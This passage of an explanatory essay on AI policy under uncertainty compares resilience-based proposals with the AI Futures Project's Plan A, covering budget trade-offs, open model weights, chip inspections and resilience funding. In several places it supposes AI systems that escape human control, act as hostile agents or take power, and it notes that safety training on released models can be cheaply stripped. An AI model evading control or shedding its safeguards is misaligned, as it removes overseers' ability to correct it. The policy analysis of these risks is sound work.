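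One way to protect budgets is to keep such probabilities out of policy until scientists agree on them. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, has some sympathy for this, although she is very worried about AI. Strict rules about evidence help people with different starting assumptions agree, but they are slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and Cotra thinks something like a scientific consensus took about another eighty years. If a government waits that long for consensus on a fast-moving technology, it will get its answer too late.

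Asking for evidence about the remedy may be more practical than asking how likely the danger is. People may never agree on the chance that an engineered virus kills a billion people, but they can check whether a new air filter removes viruses or whether a factory can switch vaccines in a month. A speculative danger with no known remedy can still justify a research grant, but not yet a large programme, because the programme would have no remedy to carry out.

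### Plans that did harm

In early 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine influenza, and experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The American government decided to vaccinate the whole population, and more than 40 million people had the injection that autumn. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse people, for every 100,000 who received it. Officials stopped the programme in December.

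Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the health department in 1978 and criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for signs that the virus was spreading. This would have kept most of the protection, although vaccination would have started later if the pandemic had come.

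A plan can also create a new danger. After 2001, airlines fitted the strong cockpit doors that Bazerman wished they had fitted earlier. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain, then flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may still have saved more lives than were lost because of them, but nobody can count the hijackings they deterred.

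A biological defence programme can go wrong even more directly, because its scientists may have to handle the germs it exists to stop. The FBI concluded that a scientist working on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. A later review by the National Research Council found the scientific evidence less conclusive than the FBI had suggested.

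These harms belong in C. If the pathogen plan did 20 points of damage in every future without a pathogen, its switching point would rise from about 8% to about 14%, so it could still be the better choice if the catastrophe were likely enough. If the plan also made a pathogen release more likely, this comparison would still overstate its value.

### Dividing the effort

So far the government has had to choose one programme, but most governments can split their money. Suppose one has 100 units to spend, x on general capacity and y on a plan for one danger. Its total benefit is:

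10√x + 40p√y, where x + y = 100

The square roots mean that each extra unit achieves less than the last, so that doubling the benefit takes four times the money. The 40 means that specific work is four times as productive as general work if the danger comes, and p is the chance that it does. The government should move money towards the plan until the last unit does equal good in either place, which happens when y/x = 16p². The plan's share of the budget is then:

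16p² / (1 + 16p²)

| Probability of the danger | Best share for the specific plan | Benefit at the best share | Benefit of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 108 | 99 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 141 | 141 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 224 | 212 |

The plan's best share of the money rises quickly with the probability of the danger. James Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying that an AI catastrophe is plausible enough to prepare for, whether people put its probability at 5%, 50% or 90%. In this model, the plan should get about 4% of the money at a probability of 5%, 80% at 50%, and 93% at 90%. Henry accepts that the odds should affect how much people spend, but he thinks they shouldn't change the direction.

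Disagreement about the odds matters less than those shares suggest. If one official puts the probability at 0.1 and another at 0.5, an even split loses about 9 points of benefit by the first official's estimate and about 11 by the second's. Following the first official when the second is right loses about 56. A compromise that neither official would choose alone can therefore be a good robust policy.

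Many plans achieve nothing until they reach a certain size, which the smooth curve doesn't show. A half-built flood barrier, for example, still lets the flood through. Suppose the first 30 units spent on the plan only pay for setting it up. The government should then spend nothing on it if the probability is below about 16%, but just over half its budget if the probability is slightly higher. Spreading the budget thinly across many plans could waste all of it, since each plan might stay too small to work.

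Even without start-up costs, a list of dangers can take most of a budget. Under the original formula, ten separate dangers, each with a probability of 0.1, would receive about 6% each and leave 38% for general capacity. A single danger with that probability would leave 86%. Before accepting this split, officials should check whether some of the ten plans need the same laboratories or staff, in which case much of the money is for general capacity.

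The formula also adds the two benefits as if neither depended on the other. But a stock of vaccine is of little use to a government that can't organise a vaccination campaign, and a capable health service can't inject a vaccine that nobody has developed. This dependence makes a very uneven split less attractive.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead compared the two approaches in a 2013 talk, *How to Compare Broad and Targeted Attempts to Shape the Far Future*. A targeted attempt addresses a particular danger, such as research on controlling advanced AI. A broad attempt, such as improving education or political institutions, aims to leave people better able to deal with whatever happens. Beckstead favoured broad work more than many others who cared about the distant future did, partly because people have found it hard to foresee which problems would matter.

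That argument weakens when a danger is already visible and has a known remedy, as with the old encryption. Broad work also already gets far more money. Governments spend much more on schools than on preventing engineered pandemics, so the next pound may do more good in pandemic prevention even if education is more valuable overall.

Broad measures can also increase a specific danger. In 2002, Bostrom recommended information technology and superintelligence, among other technologies, because they would help against many risks. He thought it would be better to get superintelligence early, since people would have to face its dangers at some point and it could help them with other dangers. Irving wants to pause work on superintelligence.

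## Where do proposals for AI policy agree and conflict?

People who write about AI policy disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether anyone will be able to control it. Some want governments to build defences that would be useful whatever happens, while others have written a detailed plan for one dangerous path. Their proposed measures overlap more than their forecasts do, but a few that would help in one future would do harm in another.

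### Defences for any kind of AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a well-known case for broad defences in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI without drastic new policies.

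They accept that they could be wrong. They think nobody can put a well-founded probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. So they want governments to prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind those policies turned out to be wrong.

Their main recommendation is resilience. They use the word a little more broadly than Wildavsky did, to include making harm less likely after a shock such as the theft of a powerful model. They call three groups of measures "no regret", meaning useful whatever AI turns out to be like:

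- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press
- building knowledge, through research on AI risks and technical expertise in government
- preparing for trouble, with early warning systems, defences against known risks and legal protection for whistleblowers

They list open releases of AI models separately, because those could backfire if AI became superintelligent.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks.

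*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), published a year before the original essay, describes how a society could organise such defences. It distinguishes between changing AI systems and changing everything around them. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a government can limit who may use it. *Adaptation* instead takes the available AI as given and reduces the harm it does, much as a town can raise its sea wall without affecting the climate.

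Some proponents of adaptation think it will become more important as AI gets cheaper to build. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $100,000 six years later, and governments would struggle to supervise everyone who could afford one.

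Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into granting access to secret files.

| Type of measure | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the dangerous use harder or riskier | Keep staff names and contact details private |
| Defence | Stops the attempt from succeeding | Train staff to spot fake emails, and let very few people open the files |
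| Remedy | Limits the damage after it succeeds | Store misleading documents among the real ones |

Bernardi and colleagues want societies to find such measures by repeating three steps. First, people work out how an AI ability could lead to harm, and how likely and serious that harm is. Next, they look for possible responses and compare their drawbacks, including any loss of useful AI. They then put the best responses into practice and measure the results to see what risk remains, which starts the cycle again. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle "resilience".

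The cycle starts from a danger someone has described, so it helps with surprises mainly through incident reports, which can reveal harm that nobody expected. It also works less well for some dangers, such as people gradually losing control to AI decision-makers. One proposed remedy is for a government agency to remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, but it could do that only if people still had enough control to enforce its orders.

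### A plan for one path

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, starts from very different expectations. It predicts that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. If they race to do so, it expects either human extinction or a tiny group of people with irreversible power. The scenario describes how governments could avoid both by following Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends Plan A rather than forecasting it, and wrote it as a story to expose weak points, a method it calls scenario scrutiny.

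The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains many of its assumptions in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

| Measure | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race | China prefers an enforced tie because it is behind |
| Each country inspects the other's AI data centres | Inspectors can find about 98.5% of existing chips, and monitoring technology is ready within a year or two |
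| Companies publish all their AI research | Other countries can use it to see what is happening and enforce the rules |
| Both countries raise a shared limit on AI's abilities, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI matches the best human experts | People can contain AI of that level in guarded data centres even if they don't fully trust it |
| Each country can disable the other's AI chips | Each can detect cheating in time |

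The plan can't last indefinitely. Alexander points out that arms control agreements tend to collapse, that a country could use hidden chips to build dangerous AI within a couple of decades, and that better methods will eventually let people train it on ordinary university computers. The plan therefore uses the delay to have millions or billions of contained AI systems work on making superintelligence safe.

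This plan is specific enough to include a payment to every citizen that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Much of the plan could still work if that forecast were wrong, but not if China refused the agreement. Alexander also says that America makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries act in their own interests. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that American leaders would accept the project's view of AI by 2028, and thought they might take over the AI companies instead.

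In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also expect AI to advance quickly, but they do not base their advice on a single path. They think AI that can speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They reject the view that everything depends on whether AI does what people intend, which holds that AI will take over if it doesn't and solve every other problem for us if it does.

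MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of challenges includes new weapons, leaders who use automated armies to stay in power, a race to claim resources in space, and whether AI systems deserve legal rights. It also includes technologies that nobody has imagined, which "might be most of them". They ask what people in 1925 could have done if the next century's ideas and inventions had arrived within ten years. People could have prepared in some ways, but even someone trying hard would not have come close to foreseeing many of the main challenges.

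They recommend both kinds of preparation, improving how people make decisions in general and working on specific challenges. They say that work can wait if AI will soon do it far better, as may happen with the search for new drugs. But people should start now if a problem will arrive before AI can help with it, if the work takes years, or if the opportunity will soon close.

Rules on autonomous weapons are one of their examples of a closing opportunity. Countries are working out those norms and laws now, and the results could affect how far they build up drone armies later.

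### What all four could accept

Some measures fit all four positions, although not every author asks for each of them.

| Measure | If AI advances slowly and people control it | If AI advances quickly or people struggle to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers | Regulators learn which uses go wrong | Governments hear earlier that a company is losing control |
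| Screen orders for synthetic DNA, track new pathogens and stock protective equipment | Fewer people die in natural outbreaks | Attackers find it harder to use AI to start an epidemic |
| Use AI to find and fix flaws in hospital and power grid software | Criminals break in less often | Hostile AI systems have fewer ways in |
| Hire technical experts into government | Officials write better rules for everyday uses | Officials can understand a warning and check an agreement |

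Even members of the two groups furthest apart agreed, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are worthwhile, and that governments need to be able to follow what AI companies are doing.

But they don't agree about how much these measures would achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor see them as a large part of the answer. The AI Futures Project could support every measure in the table and still expect disaster, because none of them stops a race. If one group wants to spend a billion pounds on hospital software and the other wants to spend the same money on inspecting data centres, agreeing that both projects are useful does little to settle which to fund.

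### Releasing model weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, change it and pass it on. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, open weights encourage innovation and stop power from concentrating, but require strong defences against misuse.

If people can control AI, open weights make those defences available to more people. A small hospital's security team can use a good model without paying a large company or asking its permission. Researchers outside the companies can also study the model closely. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if everyone relies on a few models, one flaw can affect them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

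If AI is hard to control, publishing a model's weights removes a safeguard, because the developer can no longer switch the model off, update it or refuse a dangerous request. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams can cheaply strip out the safety training. The developer also can't easily take the weights back. In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's Llama model a week after the company began sharing it with researchers.

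The decision rules described earlier can't settle this dispute. The scores below are invented, like those in the earlier tables.

| | People can control AI | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | 80 | 10 |
| Withhold the weights | 50 | 40 |

Withholding and releasing each score better in one of the two futures. Both average 45 if the futures are equally likely, and both have a largest regret of 30. Maximin favours withholding because its worst score is higher. Robust satisficing with a threshold of 50 favours neither, since each policy meets the threshold in one future. It would favour withholding if the threshold fell to 40, and releasing if it rose to 60.

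Real scores would rarely tie like this, but the two sides would disagree about them. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to be catastrophic might replace the 10 with −1,000. Withholding then has the higher expected score if the chance of that future is above about 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions make society more fragile, so they might take 20 points off withholding in both futures. If the scores for releasing stay as they were, releasing then has the higher expected score unless the chance of uncontrolled AI is above about 83%.

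Neither policy does fairly well in every future, unlike general capacity in the earlier tables. The two futures require opposite actions, so a government has to decide how likely people are to lose control and how bad that would be. If it won't assign a probability, it still has to decide how cautious to be.

Option value seems to favour withholding model weights, since a developer can publish them later but can't take them back. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously pursuing open releases for now while preparing to change course. They group this policy with having several regulators instead of one, which a government could reverse by passing a law to merge them. A government could also stop future releases of weights, but it couldn't recall those already published.

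Withholding a model's weights also keeps fewer options open than it seems to, because someone else may publish a similar model. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that the capabilities available to the public were at most a few months behind the most advanced ones, so one company keeping its weights private may not delay the danger for long. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, which at least gives defenders those months to prepare.

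Plan A would open some parts of AI development and restrict others. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but keep the models themselves in guarded data centres. The writers who most fear losing control of AI want to publish the methods for building it because they think secret research would be worse. A reader quoted in *AI 2040 Plan A*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, objects that nobody could undo publication if it proved to be a mistake, and that uncertainty is a reason to prefer plans people can amend.

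The slowdown in Plan A has a similar problem. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the agreement fails after computing power has built up, progress might be much faster than if nobody had slowed down. For someone who thinks an uncontrolled race is 99% likely to kill everyone, this adds little to the danger. But if the risk from a race was 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented a sudden leap, the plan could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

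Under the plan, each side could disable the other's chips. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and American chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. This might deter cheating, but a false alarm or a hacker could then shut down much of the economy.

### Opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty

Both sides also argue from the fact that nobody can foresee what AI will do. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) praised *AI as Normal Technology* but asked what would follow if it were wrong. He noted that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

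Kapoor and Narayanan replied that month in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, he argued that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect, and that this justifies extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from selling a product. They think this unpredictability is instead a reason to favour resilience, which spreads defences across society and still works if the danger comes from an unexpected direction. They argue that a restriction relies on a single barrier, so there may be nothing else in the way if someone gets past it.

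They think governments need strong reasons for measures that take effect before there is evidence of harm, restrict companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. They describe how the American government once limited exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it, because officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide. The government later relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

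That example shows how much harm a restriction can do, but Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on nuclear weapons have been at least partly enforceable. So there is historical evidence for both sides, and AI's unpredictability doesn't settle which is right. Thompson's conclusion holds only if some unforeseen harm would be too severe to recover from and a restriction could prevent it, while Kapoor and Narayanan's holds only if most surprises will do familiar kinds of damage. Cars and social media also had unpredictable effects, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, but people could recover from the mistakes they made with cars.

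Unpredictability is also a problem for many restrictions. If nobody knows which abilities will be dangerous, regulators can't know which models to restrict. A rule for the largest models would miss a danger from a small one. Only a very broad restriction, such as a pause on all advanced AI, avoids this problem, and it would also be the most expensive.

The two sides disagree about whether restrictions could work. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are well known. Alexander replies in effect that AI has a bottleneck too, because only a few companies can design or make the most advanced chips. Both seem partly right. Controlling chips can slow the training of new models, but it does little to stop people from using a model they have already copied, and it will matter less as training gets cheaper.

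### Can governments build resilience?

To build resilience, a government has to pass laws, find money, coordinate its agencies and help thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government is not known for doing these things well. They blame decades of added procedures and rules that let many people block a decision. Restrictions on companies can look more attractive because a president can impose some of them alone.

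They propose that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which would also help with the next technology. This is sensible but slow, and people have long asked for it. But restrictions also require competent officials, for example to inspect every large data centre in China, and a government that can't organise software updates for its hospitals may struggle to do that.

The more useful difference between resilience and restriction is how they fail. Suppose ten organisations each have an 80% chance of putting their defences in place. On average, eight will succeed and protect the people who depend on them. A single restriction with an 80% chance of working protects either everyone or no one. The average protection is the same, but resilience almost always protects some people.

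This favours resilience when each organisation's failure affects mainly its own users, as when criminals attack one hospital, but not when one organisation's failure can endanger many other people. If ten companies make synthetic DNA and each independently has an 80% chance of screening its orders properly, the chance that all ten do so is about 11%, and an attacker needs just one that doesn't. A government with little capacity might therefore leave most software security to many separate organisations and concentrate its own efforts on problems like DNA screening.

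### Is resilience fast enough?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overturn any calculation of what AI can't do. Narayanan (2026) accepts part of this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he says that his framework is the right way to think about AI's effects "unless and until" the pattern breaks, for example because AI begins to improve itself. If that happens, defences that take ten years to build may not be ready in time.

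Resilience may be too slow even without such a break. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually because organisations take a long time to change. But they concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Defenders usually do. A hospital, for example, has to find money, test new software and train its staff, so the same delay that protects workers from sudden job losses also leaves hospitals exposed to attack.

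Kapoor and Narayanan are encouraged by the history of *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and defenders have benefited. But a fuzzer mostly reports that a program has crashed, and someone still has to work out how to exploit the flaw. AI that can also turn the flaw into a working attack helps attackers more than a fuzzer does. The history of fuzzers is therefore a reason to give defenders such AI tools, but not a reason to expect the same balance between attack and defence.

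The time that restrictions gain can be useful here. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and a similar open model arrives after six months. The hospitals would then be exposed for 12 months. If restrictions delay the open model by another six months, the exposure falls to six months. Starting the repairs six months earlier would reduce it by the same amount.

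Kapoor and Narayanan say that if restrictions cause a delay of only a few months, resilience is the urgent priority. The example supports their view, because a delay does no good if nobody uses it. But it also shows that a short delay can help people who are already preparing.

AI may also speed up some defences. It can repair software quickly, and MacAskill and Moorhouse hope it will improve forecasting and help officials judge policies. It can't as easily speed up fitting new ventilation in every school or negotiating with a suspicious rival. Work that depends on construction, training or treaties should therefore start early, while more of the software work can wait.

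### Money for resilience

The largest pledge came from the AI industry. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, said it would commit $25 billion to health research and what it called AI resilience. It didn't say then how it would divide the money.

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a model that was unusually good at hacking, to help them secure their software. It offered them up to $100 million in credits for using its models. OpenAI also has a grant programme for cybersecurity. Kapoor and Narayanan consider both efforts important but insufficient, and are particularly worried about schools, hospitals and small government agencies. Companies that give away credits also gain customers, and an organisation without security staff may have nobody to use the credits.

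The American government has mostly supported research and made plans. In August 2025, its defence research agency, DARPA, finished a two-year competition to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws, and awarded the winning team $4 million. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the government called for a centre to share information about AI-related security threats and for better screening of DNA orders. It also encouraged companies to release open-weight models, which makes these defences more necessary.

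Its other decisions that year weakened resilience. The federal agency that helps hospitals and utilities protect their networks lost about a third of its staff, and the health department began closing the mRNA vaccine projects mentioned earlier. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan cited a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination on cyber risks, but could cite no federal action that followed from it.

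In June 2025 the British government made a larger commitment to protect against a more familiar danger, announcing £1 billion for a national biosecurity centre at Weybridge, where scientists study animal diseases, including some that can spread to people. The laboratories would be useful whether or not AI made new diseases more likely.

Such spending makes it hard to say how much anyone devotes to resilience against AI. In climate policy, Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that adaptation receives 27% of all funding. Nobody appears to have published a similar figure for AI, and much of the relevant money is in budgets for hospitals, power grids and disease control. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that treating existing dangers as AI risks, and then prioritising AI-specific remedies, would be "highly counterproductive", so they would not want governments to move this money into AI programmes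 just to make it easier to count.
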